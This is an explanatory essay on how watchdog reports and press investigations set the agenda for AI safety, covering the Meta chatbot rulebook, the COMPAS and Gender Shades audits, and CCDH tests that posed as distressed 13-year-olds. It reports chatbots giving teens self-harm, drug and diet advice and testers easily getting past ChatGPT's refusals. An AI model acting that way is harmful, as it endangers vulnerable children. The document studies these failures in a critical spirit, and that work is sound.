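# How watchdog reports and press investigations set the agenda for AI safety debates

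## How a report becomes a public issue

Advocacy groups and journalists have brought many of the known problems with artificial intelligence (AI) to public notice. Advocacy and monitoring groups publish watchdog reports, in which they test or document a company's conduct and usually demand a change. Journalists publish press investigations, which reveal facts a company or government had not made public. Companies, legislators and courts may then respond, and the problem either becomes a public issue or stops getting attention.

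A case from August 2025 followed the usual sequence. On 14 August the news agency Reuters disclosed an internal rulebook at Meta, the owner of Facebook, that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play, which a spokesperson called erroneous, after receiving questions from Reuters earlier that month, according to the Denver Gazette's *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report* (2025). The next morning Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chaired a subcommittee on crime, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to announce an investigation. He gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft of the rulebook and the records of who had decided to change it. *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), from Hawley's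 office, includes the full letter. Because the letter came without a subpoena, it fell short of a formal inquiry, in which an official uses legal powers to demand information.

The senator's letter came barely a day after the story, too soon for public opinion to form or for anyone to measure it. Researchers who study the press have long asked whether the public matters at all in such sequences.

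### Agenda-setting, agenda-building and framing

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), by McCombs and Shaw, is the classic test of the idea. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly settled on a candidate, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's campaign news. The correlation between the weight of each issue in the coverage and its weight in the voters' answers was 0.967 for prominent news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper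 quotes an earlier observation by the political scientist Bernard Cohen that newspapers often fail to change their readers' opinions but are "stunningly successful" at influencing which subjects readers think about.

The numbers are less conclusive than they look. They cover only a few issues (the paper's tables list five) and pool all the voters. Correlations for individual outlets ranged from 0.96 for *The New York Times* to 0.30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. A correlation also cannot establish whether voters followed editors or editors followed the public, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that they had not proved an effect. They did weaken the rival explanation that people mostly noticed news about their own side. If that were true, voters' priorities should have matched the coverage of their favoured party best, but in 18 of 24 comparisons they matched the news as a whole better.

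Scores of studies followed. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), two of whom had proposed the hypothesis, judged the results mixed but supportive overall, often of a causal effect. The support was strongest for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy. If that pattern holds for AI, coverage should sway the public more on systems that escape human control, which hardly anyone has witnessed, than on chatbots that children use at home.

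An issue can be a high priority for the public without being on a legislature's agenda at all. Media scholars have tended to study the public's priorities and policy scholars the legislature's. In *A Failure to Communicate*, Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013) called on the two fields to bridge this split. The concept of agenda-building covers both, since it describes how journalists, advocates and officials together turn a matter into a policy issue. The sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang, whose study of Watergate is quoted in Kramer's *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, stressed that influence in this process runs in every direction, so officials shape the news as well as react to it.

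Framing concerns what sort of problem people think they are looking at. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a given text need not do all four. Hawley did all four in his letter. He defined the problem as chatbots that court children, attributed it to the people at Meta who approved the rules, condemned it as "reprehensible and outrageous", and proposed a remedy that began with an investigation. Meta agreed with him about what the rulebook had contained but called the passages erroneous. In that frame, the cause was a mistake in a document, and deleting the passages had already fixed it.

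A small change in wording can frame the same facts differently. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. About 72% chose the programme that would certainly save 200 people over a gamble with the same average result. When the psychologists described the certain outcome as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Anyone reporting a chatbot test faces a similar choice, because they can write that four answers in ten were harmful or that six in ten passed. Entman cautioned that readers have their own ideas, so a frame that a researcher finds in a text may have no effect on its audience.

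### Two models of reform

Many investigative reporters explain their influence with what scholars call the mobilisation model, in which exposure angers the public, the public presses officials, and officials act. This is a flattering picture of democracy because it gives citizens the deciding role.

Protess, Cook and colleagues (1992), in *The Journalism of Outrage*, tested it against six American investigations, on subjects that included fraud in home health care, police brutality and kidney dialysis. They followed each investigation from the reporters' first idea to the aftermath and compared opinion surveys from before and after publication. Kaplan (2008), in *Investigating the Investigators*, a dissertation on the profession, describes their findings in detail. The stories sped up reform in all six cases and made the problem a priority for officials in five. But the reforms did not depend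 on how strongly the public had reacted. In most of the cases officials announced their proposals before the full investigation had come out, and in many of them reporters and officials had worked on the agenda together beforehand. The researchers called this "coalition journalism". It lets officials present themselves as helping to solve the problem before anyone blames them for it. In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983), in *Media and agenda setting*, a story made the issue more important to the public, but the change in policy came from journalists and government staff working together.

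In the revised model, the public's mood can still make reform easier or harder. Reform also requires that officials accept the problem is real, that a workable policy is available, and that the political climate favours action. According to Kaplan, Protess and colleagues also distinguished three kinds of official response: hearings and commissions, sanctions against particular people or firms, and changes in law or regulation. The distinction is useful for AI reports because their sponsors may count any official reaction as a success. Hawley's announcement belonged in the first category because he promised to look into the matter, but nobody had yet been sanctioned and no rule had changed.

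Six cases from American newsrooms before the web are weak evidence for a general rule, and journalists have not given up the older belief that the public is crucial to reform. Kaplan found that reporters still held it in 2008, although they contacted policymakers about their stories more often than reporters had two decades before. A third view is that organised groups are needed to turn reporting into reform. Mark Lee Hunter, an investigative journalist and scholar quoted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), holds that mobilisation fails unless civil society supports the reporters and keeps pushing for change. In AI, such groups often do the testing themselves.

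In one episode from November 2026, an official was involved before publication. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate malicious uses of commercial AI. She announced hearings the same day the office published its findings on attack planning, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. That left no time for public anger to influence her decision. However, a senator who commissions a government audit has every reason to act on it. The Meta sequence is harder to interpret, because speed alone does not prove that reporters and senators cooperated. Senator Edward Markey's office had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, almost two years before the leak, so at least some of the political interest predated it.

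### The actors and what they gain

Few campaign groups can reach a large audience on their own, so they need the press. The Communication Initiative describes the same dependence among social movements generally. Campaign groups also need supporters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's page *AI companies must stop putting people at risk* summarises the group's chatbot research above a petition and a mailing list sign-up box. Research can also be used in court. In a release that appears in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the center said that its work was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and that Virginia was using it against Elon Musk's companies. This is the center's own assessment, and a court may weigh the research differently.

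Research nonprofits put more emphasis on measurement, although the line between them and campaigners is blurred. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), for example, assesses six AI models' answers to questions about US elections. Common Sense Media, which advises families on digital media, both tests products and campaigns about them. It also takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose services it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Such organisations benefit from being cited. Five days after the Reuters story, which was based on a leak, senators sent Meta a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2025), that cited a Common Sense Media survey from the month before alongside the Reuters articles in its footnotes.

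Newsrooms gain readers from their reporting, and increasingly they also have to show that it has results. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Case for Media Impact* attributes this partly to the philanthropists who pay for reporting, partly to the hope of building an audience, and at some outlets to experiments with advertising. Prizes also reward results. When the Goldsmith Awards praised an investigation of health insurers' billing, they listed the congressional inquiries that followed as part of its impact. A newsroom therefore has a reason to want a senator's letter, whether or not the letter leads to further action.

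Reports give legislators a chance to lead, as Protess and colleagues observed. Regulators get leads they did not have to find themselves and evidence to compare with what a company has told them. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the American states, can respond to a report by demanding the company's internal records and suing. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* that a coalition of them asked OpenAI for documents in June 2026. A watchdog's test gives an attorney general a first look at a product before the state has spent any money on its own experts.

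Companies are the usual targets, but they also help build the agenda by disputing methods, supplying their own evidence and working on the remedy. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of its products in the same period as outside criticism of its teen safeguards. A company that cannot keep a problem off the agenda may still gain a good deal from helping to define the solution. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, as US states moved to regulate chatbots, technology companies tried to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

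### Two meanings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" can refer to preventing harm to people who use today's products or appear in their output, such as a teenager who gets self-harm advice from a chatbot or a stranger whom an image tool depicts naked. It can also refer to preventing catastrophe, whether people cause it with AI's help or a system escapes its developers' control. Both concerns have reached Congress. In September 2026, senators of both parties questioned OpenAI about a breach of the AI startup Hugging Face, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) linked their questions to growing concern in Washington about programs that elude human control.

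Watchdogs differ in which risks they investigate. Common Sense Media concentrates on children's use of products already on sale. Other organisations grade frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, on their preparations for catastrophe. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's work falls between the two when it tests whether chatbots will help a user plan a bombing. Watchdogs differ partly because some risks are easier for outsiders to test. In a simulated-user test, anyone can open an account posing as a 13-year-old, but an outsider has few ways to test for loss of control and must rely on company disclosures and insiders.

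News outlets cover some AI risks more than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms described in 31,252 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks drew the most coverage. Risks from the interaction between people and AI systems, the category closest to the chatbot cases, drew much less. In the United States, right-leaning outlets focused most on malicious actors, while left-leaning outlets focused most on socioeconomic and environmental harm. The sample excludes most paywalled articles. It also ends ten months before the Meta leak, so it may understate the attention that chatbots and children have received since.

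### Authenticated, reviewed, replicated

Once a report is on the agenda, its readers need to know how far anyone else has checked it. A document is "authenticated" when the company or another party has confirmed that it is genuine, as Meta did with its rulebook. This establishes that the rules existed, but not how often a chatbot acted on them or with whom. Hawley conflated the two in his letter, writing that Meta had acknowledged "the veracity of these reports", when the company had confirmed that the document was genuine but disowned the passages at issue.

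A finding is "reviewed" when a second party has read or watched the material behind it, as when a newspaper reads the full transcripts of a chatbot test before writing about the test. A reviewer can tell whether the quotations are accurate and whether the testers were right to label certain answers harmful. Old transcripts can't show whether the same prompts would get the same answers next week, because chatbots vary their replies and companies keep changing the products.

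Settling some disputes over a report requires replicating its finding with new data. In one dispute from October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm, had reported in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that explicit talk of suicide on newly linked accounts set off no alerts to parents. According to Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Rereading the conversations would not show whether an alert would have gone out a day later. A second team could check by testing fully linked accounts, but if the alerts then worked, the company might have fixed them in the meantime.

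A finding can pass one of these checks and fail another, or not be open to it at all. A leaked memo may be genuine, but nobody can replicate it. A second team may reproduce a harmful-response rate (the share of recorded answers that testers judged harmful) and still rely on a definition of harm that others reject. There are also disputes that no check can settle. Common Sense Media treated it as a failure that teenagers could leave ChatGPT's Study Mode during hours their parents had set aside for study. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that they could, and said it had designed the feature that way.

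## Statistical audits of systems in use: criminal risk scores and face analysis

In a statistical audit, investigators collect a system's answers about many people and count how often it was wrong for each group. The two best-known examples date from the 2010s and tested much simpler software than today's chatbots. Their age is an advantage because researchers have had years to recheck the numbers, and we can now see what companies and courts did afterwards.

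### Machine Bias

ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, published the earlier of the two audits, *Machine Bias*, in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The vendor, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race, on matters such as past arrests, friends' drug use and whether a parent had gone to prison. Judges in some places saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and judges in several states saw them at sentencing.

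In 2014 Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts and asked the federal sentencing commission to study them. The commission did not launch a study, so the reporters did their own.

The reporters opened the article with two people, each arrested over goods worth about $80. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was back in prison. Because the reporters picked this pair, it is weak evidence of how often such cases occur, and the case for bias depends on the statistics.

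ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County sheriff's office gave the reporters scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used the program at that stage. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

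For most of the analysis, the reporters defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. After they removed people with less than two years of records, 7,214 people remained. They treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe called medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white ones as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white ones as low risk. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white ones. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, the reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher score.

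All of these figures describe the scores, which affect defendants only if somebody acts on them. In Broward, defendants with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but ProPublica acknowledged that they may simply have been poorer and less able to pay bond. The judge who handled most of the county's release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

### The replies

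Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, and in its *Response to ProPublica* it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's main argument used one of the reporters' own findings. Of the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag indicated roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. The company said that it had designed the program this way, and that a test that is right equally often for every group cannot be biased.

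Three criminologists reached a similar view separately. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data for 5,278 Black and white defendants using standards from educational and psychological testing. Under those standards a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They found little sign of that:

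| COMPAS rating | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

If anything, the ratings slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues objected that the reporters had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had built the general and violent reoffending scales for people on probation or parole. They also said the reporters had combined three risk levels into two, treated a difference in average scores as bias, ignored existing standards for testing bias, and made too much of a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

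The last complaint is fair, but the others are weaker than they look. Broward County did use the scores before trial, so the reporters tested the program as it was used on defendants. The choice of cut-off also did not create the gap. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that when only "high" scores counted as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged, among those with no new arrest.

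In the same response, ProPublica conceded a small error, overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 people, but the response also contained a larger, unacknowledged error. ProPublica had calculated how much more often COMPAS flagged people who were later arrested again than people who were not. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The reporters concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own figures, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, show the opposite. The ratio measures how much a flag should change an estimate of someone's risk, and the estimates before the flag were different for the two groups.

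### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were dividing by different totals. Four quantities are enough to follow the argument:

- The base rate (p) is the share of a group who have a new arrest.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people *without* a new arrest whom the program had flagged.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people *with* a new arrest whom it had rated low risk.
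- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.

ProPublica compared the false-positive and false-negative rates. Northpointe compared the predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation ties all four together:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program scores two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people will be arrested again, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, 60% of the people the program flags will be arrested again, so by Northpointe's standard it works equally well in both. It also flags 60% of the people in each group who will be arrested again, so the false-negative rate is 40% in both.

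In group A, the program correctly flags 30 of the 50 people who will be arrested again and wrongly flags 20 others. In group B, it correctly flags 12 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 others. Group A has 50 people who will have no new arrest, so 20 wrong flags give a false-positive rate of 40%. Group B has 80 such people, so 8 wrong flags give a rate of 10%. A person who will have no new arrest is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

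Equalizing one measure across the groups makes the other unequal. To lower group A's false-positive rate to 10% while still catching the same 30 people, the program could make only 5 wrong flags. Then 30 of its 35 flags, or 86%, would be correct, and a flag would be far more likely to be correct in group A than in group B. This conflict is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a program that satisfied Northpointe's standard had to fail ProPublica's to some degree.

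The equation does not determine how large the failure must be or which measure matters more. A judge who wants to know what a score of 8 means will care about predictive value, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend will care about the chance of getting an 8 anyway. In its first reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who sided with the defendant, arguing that due process exists to protect people from false accusation.

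Chouldechova also calculated how the gap would affect sentences if a flag automatically added time. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence length between the groups equals the added time multiplied by the difference in false-positive rates. At Broward's rates, adding a year for everyone flagged would make those Black defendants' sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of their white counterparts.

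The data also record arrests rather than crimes, a problem no formula can remove. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that part. Flores and colleagues listed the reliance on new arrests among the limitations of their study, and it limits the original audit just as much.

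### A mistake that everyone missed

The reporters published their data, and three years later the economist Barenstein found a serious error in it (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). Anyone the county scored after 1 April 2014 could not have had two full years of records by the time the reporters collected them. The reporters dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. This left 998 people in the data who should not have been there and raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

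| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The central finding held because the error could not affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on people without a new arrest. Correcting it lowered the predictive values Northpointe relied on by eight to ten points, so about half of the flags were wrong. Northpointe and the criminologists had both used the same files, and Barenstein notes that neither spotted the error.

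COMPAS was a mediocre predictor, but it was better than ProPublica's original article suggested when it called the program "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip." The article based that phrase on the finding that 61% of the people the program flagged had a new arrest. Flagging people at random would have been right 45% of the time in the published data. In the corrected data, the program was right 52% of the time, and random flagging would have been right 36% of the time.

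### What the dispute changed

ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS risk scores changed research a good deal. Its later article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how four groups of scholars, working separately, found the same conflict between two standards of fairness within months. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, had hoped to fix the program. After working through the Broward data, he and two colleagues proved that no risk score could have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups when base rates differ. Others looked for the least bad compromise. Chouldechova found a way of reading the COMPAS scores that made them wrong equally often for both groups. This widened the gap in predictive value, which stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants.

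Barenstein considers the Broward files perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness, and researchers still use them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) uses them to examine whether anything besides the scores explains racial differences in how soon people reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which analyses 60,789 COMPAS records, still uses a score of 5 as the cutoff.

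Researchers have reviewed the finding about as thoroughly as any in the field, but reanalyzing the same files cannot replicate it. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* cautions that results from Broward, a single county, may not hold in places with different criminal justice practices. The program's accuracy there does seem typical. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) used the scores together with race to predict reoffending, and the resulting model ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender 68% of the time, in line with studies of COMPAS elsewhere. This doesn't show whether the racial gap in errors is also typical.

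Courts and counties changed much less. When the article appeared, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had already heard arguments from Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to eight and a half years after a judge remarked that COMPAS identified him as a high risk. That July, the court ruled against Loomis, holding that judges could still consider the scores as long as a score did not decide the sentence. But it required every presentence report containing a score to carry written cautions, including that some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The opinion, posted by California Courts (2024), cites the ProPublica analysis, notes that Northpointe disputes it, and states in a footnote that the court does not endorse any particular study. The opinion also relies on other research, so the article was one of several influences on the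 ruling.

A decade on, ProPublica's audit has done far more to prompt study of COMPAS than to end its use. Broward County officials told ProPublica they had made no changes in how they used the scores, either after the article or after the academic papers. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page describes a framework in which the program informs decisions from arrest to final discharge. The University of Oxford's *United States of America*, an overview of AI in criminal justice, lists COMPAS among the tools that American courts use before trial and at sentencing.

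### Gender Shades

Face analysis was easier to audit in one respect, because the companies sold access to their systems and anyone could upload a picture. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard photo collections that researchers used to test face analysis systems, so a system could do badly on dark-skinned faces and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified their skin using a scale developed by dermatologists. The products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, depending on the product.

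Unlike the Broward audit, this one left little room for argument over definitions. The right answer did not depend on police behaviour or on events two years later, and the companies could improve their systems for darker-skinned women without making them worse for anyone else. They also had a commercial interest in doing so.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same faces through new versions of the three products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

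| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit had improved, most of all on the group for which it had found them weakest. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were still making errors at roughly the old rate. The comparison resembles an experiment in public shaming, with Amazon and Kairos as the control group.

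The comparison can't establish that publicity caused the improvement, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the first time, and they may also have been improving from a worse start. Five companies is a very small sample, and the named companies differed from the others in other ways too. The named companies also knew which faces the auditors had used, so some of their progress may have been specific to that test. Publicity is still a plausible cause, given the speed of the change and where it was concentrated. The comparison clearly shows that the problem was fixable at the time, since Microsoft had almost eliminated it while Amazon was selling a product that misclassified nearly one in three darker-skinned women.

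IBM's response to the first audit shows why an outside retest was worth doing. The company announced that its updated system misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in a similar set of faces it had compiled itself. In the retest, the auditors found an error rate for IBM almost five times as high.

Amazon disputed the relevance of the test. In January 2019 Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud computing division, argued that guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police use the technology for, and that the auditors had not tested the current version. The tasks do differ, and an error rate for the first cannot be applied to the second. But a government audit published in December 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found disparities in matching too. It covered 189 face recognition algorithms, most of them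 commercial, but not Amazon's, which the company had not submitted. In one-to-one matching, many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often for African American and Asian faces as for white ones, although the best algorithms showed much smaller differences.

In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. The announcements came within days of one another, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. The audits had at least given campaigners a specific, well-documented complaint by the time the political climate changed.

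### When outside audits lead to accountability

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked so well, so it is a poor guide to what audits usually achieve. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, surveyed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Much depended on the auditor's institutional setting as well as the audit's design.

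Limited access is one constraint on audits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people who can only send a system questions and read its answers will miss faults that they could find by examining its inner workings, its training data or the developer's own tests. Both classic audits worked from the outside, and they succeeded because the question was narrow and there was a record to check the answers against. Those conditions are harder to meet with a chatbot that can talk about anything. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, want developers to give outside testers legal protection and a channel for reporting flaws, as software companies have long done for people who find security holes.

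A law requiring audits may produce few public ones. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may still have been complying with the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do.

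## Tests that pose as teenagers in distress

Outsiders have no record of what ChatGPT tells teenagers in private, whereas ProPublica could check COMPAS against court records. Watchdogs therefore run simulated-user tests, in which researchers hold the conversations themselves. The researchers often pose as 13-year-olds, the youngest users OpenAI allows.

### How the test works

The best-known example is *Fake Friend*, a report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published in August 2025. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes the design:

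1. The researchers invented three 13-year-old Americans, drawing on studies of the harms that vulnerable teenagers face online. Bridget was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs.
2. They opened a ChatGPT account for each persona.
3. They put 20 prompts to the chatbot from each account, in conversations of up to two hours.
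4. Because chatbots vary their replies, they also ran the 60 prompts 20 times through the developer interface (API), which lets software send text to a model without using the app. This produced 1,200 answers.
5. They classified each answer as harmful or not, which gave the harmful-response rate.

Vilcarino (2025) reported in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* that 53% of ChatGPT's answers (638 of 1,200) were harmful. In 47% of the harmful answers, ChatGPT also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

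Outsiders checked the report's conversations more closely than its rate. Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. They found detailed, personalised plans for drug use, very restrictive diets and self-injury, although ChatGPT usually warned against the behaviour first and often gave a crisis hotline. The rate depends on CCDH's own classification of the 1,200 answers. Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, told Vilcarino that full transcripts were in the report or available from his researchers, which would let others repeat the classification.

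OpenAI did not directly address the findings. It told the reporters that some conversations start harmless and shift to sensitive topics, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress. Such shifts don't explain much of what CCDH found, since CCDH recorded the first self-harm advice to Bridget within two minutes.

Ahmed said that his researchers "weren't trying to trick ChatGPT", but they also reported as a finding that they could easily get past its refusals. The single rate of 53% doesn't distinguish a teenager who asks once and accepts a refusal from one who keeps trying.

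### CCDH's later tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after CCDH published *Fake Friend*. For *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025), CCDH sent 120 prompts each to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers, or 53%. This matches the percentage in *Fake Friend*, but the two figures come from different models and different numbers of prompts and answers.

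| Test | Model or user | Design | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend*, August 2025 | GPT-4o | 60 prompts, 20 times each | 53% |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety*, 2025 | GPT-5 | 120 prompts | 53% |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety*, 2025 | GPT-4o | 120 prompts | 43% |
| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | ChatGPT with simulated children | Without bypasses | 41% |
| *Safety Not Found*, November 2026 | ChatGPT with simulated children | With bypasses | 82% |

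CCDH itself has mixed these figures up. In slides on the group's research, Kaun (2026) gives 43% as the result of *Fake Friend*, which contradicts the 638 answers out of 1,200. The figure probably comes from the second test, where GPT-4o's rate was 43%.

CCDH presented the second test as evidence that the new model was more dangerous than the old one, but the difference in harmful answers is weak evidence for that. The older model's 43% rate is about 52 harmful answers out of 120, and GPT-5 gave only about 11 more. If the answers were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much roughly 15% of the time. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more conclusive, because both models faced the same topics. The gap in follow-ups, which Kaun reports as 99% for GPT-5 and 9% for the older model, is far too large to be due to chance.

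That gap is harder to interpret. In *Fake Friend*, 47% of GPT-4o's harmful answers included a follow-up suggestion, so the two tests may have counted different things. A follow-up can also suggest something safer. In one exchange that CCDH published from a separate test, GPT-5 offered to replace a dangerously restrictive diet with a more nutritious one. That is still a poor suggestion for a child with an eating disorder, but it differs from offering to make the first diet stricter.

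In September 2025, CCDH separately tested whether OpenAI responds when a child complains. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* explains that OpenAI directs EU users to a web form as part of its compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Researchers posed as Mimi, a 13-year-old from Dublin, and held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 worst answers, one at a time. Over the following two weeks they received one reply, which came after seven days and did not identify which report it concerned.

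This result depends much less on how anyone defines harm, because the researchers were counting emails. But the sample is weak because all 20 reports came from one account on one day, and OpenAI may have handled them as a single complaint. OpenAI may also have read the reports without answering them. Having 20 accounts report one answer each would be a better test and would take little work.

*Safety Not Found* followed in November 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Simulated children received harmful answers 41% of the time, and 82% of the time when the researchers used simple bypasses, according to CCDH's release in Newsroom America. Reporting the two rates separately was an improvement on *Fake Friend*. A parent can take the lower rate as showing what happens when a child asks directly, and the higher rate as showing how well the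 safeguards withstand a child who is determined to get an answer. CCDH also reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child seemed to be in crisis.

A change in the list of prompts could alone account for most of ChatGPT's apparent improvement in the table, from 53% to 41% in 15 months. GPT-4o scored 53% on one list and 43% on another within the same year.

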